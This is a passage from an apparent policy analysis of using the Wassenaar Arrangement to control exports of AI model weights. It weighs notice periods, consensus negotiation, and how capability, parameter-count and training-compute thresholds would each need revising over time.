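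The main practical benefit is that suppliers cannot easily undercut each other. If only the United States controlled a type of machine tool, a German or Japanese manufacturer could take the order. This argument is weaker for weights, because China, one of the two countries with the most capable developers, is outside Wassenaar, and its companies publish some of the strongest open-weight models. Bromley and Maletta suggest that members reconsider China's stalled application, though they acknowledge that this would be very difficult at present.

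Exporters benefit from knowing that the EU list will change once a year, usually in late autumn, and from being able to read Wassenaar's decision about eleven months beforehand. An American company had no such warning in June 2026. But early notice also gives a company time to transfer weights before the control takes effect. A control on weights would need an interim restriction, or at least a registration duty like China's, for the months between the decision and the change in law.

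Negotiation also forces governments to justify an entry to countries that would lose sales because of it. Those countries have a strong incentive to point out that buyers can get the same product elsewhere, or that the threshold covers harmless goods. Members sometimes use the review to shorten the list, as they did in 2025 when they removed the temperature sensors. But consensus does not guarantee good drafting, since every member agreed to the flawed intrusion-software entries of 2013.

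Wassenaar negotiations can be useful even when they fail to reach consensus. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that a growing number of countries have adopted controls that members proposed and discussed there before Russia blocked them. For model weights, the Experts Group could work out how to count training compute or run a capability test. Governments could then copy that method into their own lists even if the plenary didn't approve it, and their entries would at least measure models in the same way.

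### Which figures need the fewest revisions?

A capability threshold tied to a particular danger would need the fewest revisions, because officials would have to change the number only if defences improved or they learned more about what attackers can do. If the control list specified only the method and the score, approved laboratories could replace the test problems each year without amending the entry. Members would have to trust one another's laboratories, which is hard to imagine between the United States and Russia but feasible in a smaller group.

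Relative thresholds need little rewording because they move with the index, but they suit a control meant to protect a lead better than one meant to contain a fixed capability.

A parameter-count threshold needs frequent revision, and nobody has a good estimate of how often. Qwen3.8-27B outscored the far larger ERNIE 5.0 on several tests, but a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary models.

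A training compute threshold goes out of date faster than thresholds on the other measures, and in a predictable direction. The rules for counting compute could last much longer, so a shared list might set the rules and leave the threshold to a faster procedure. If Wassenaar had to set the threshold too, it would need a wide margin, even as a first filter. Suppose the threshold had to last three years from its proposal until a replacement took effect. For a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP, it would have to start between 10^23 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Training StarCoder in 2023 took close to the lower figure.
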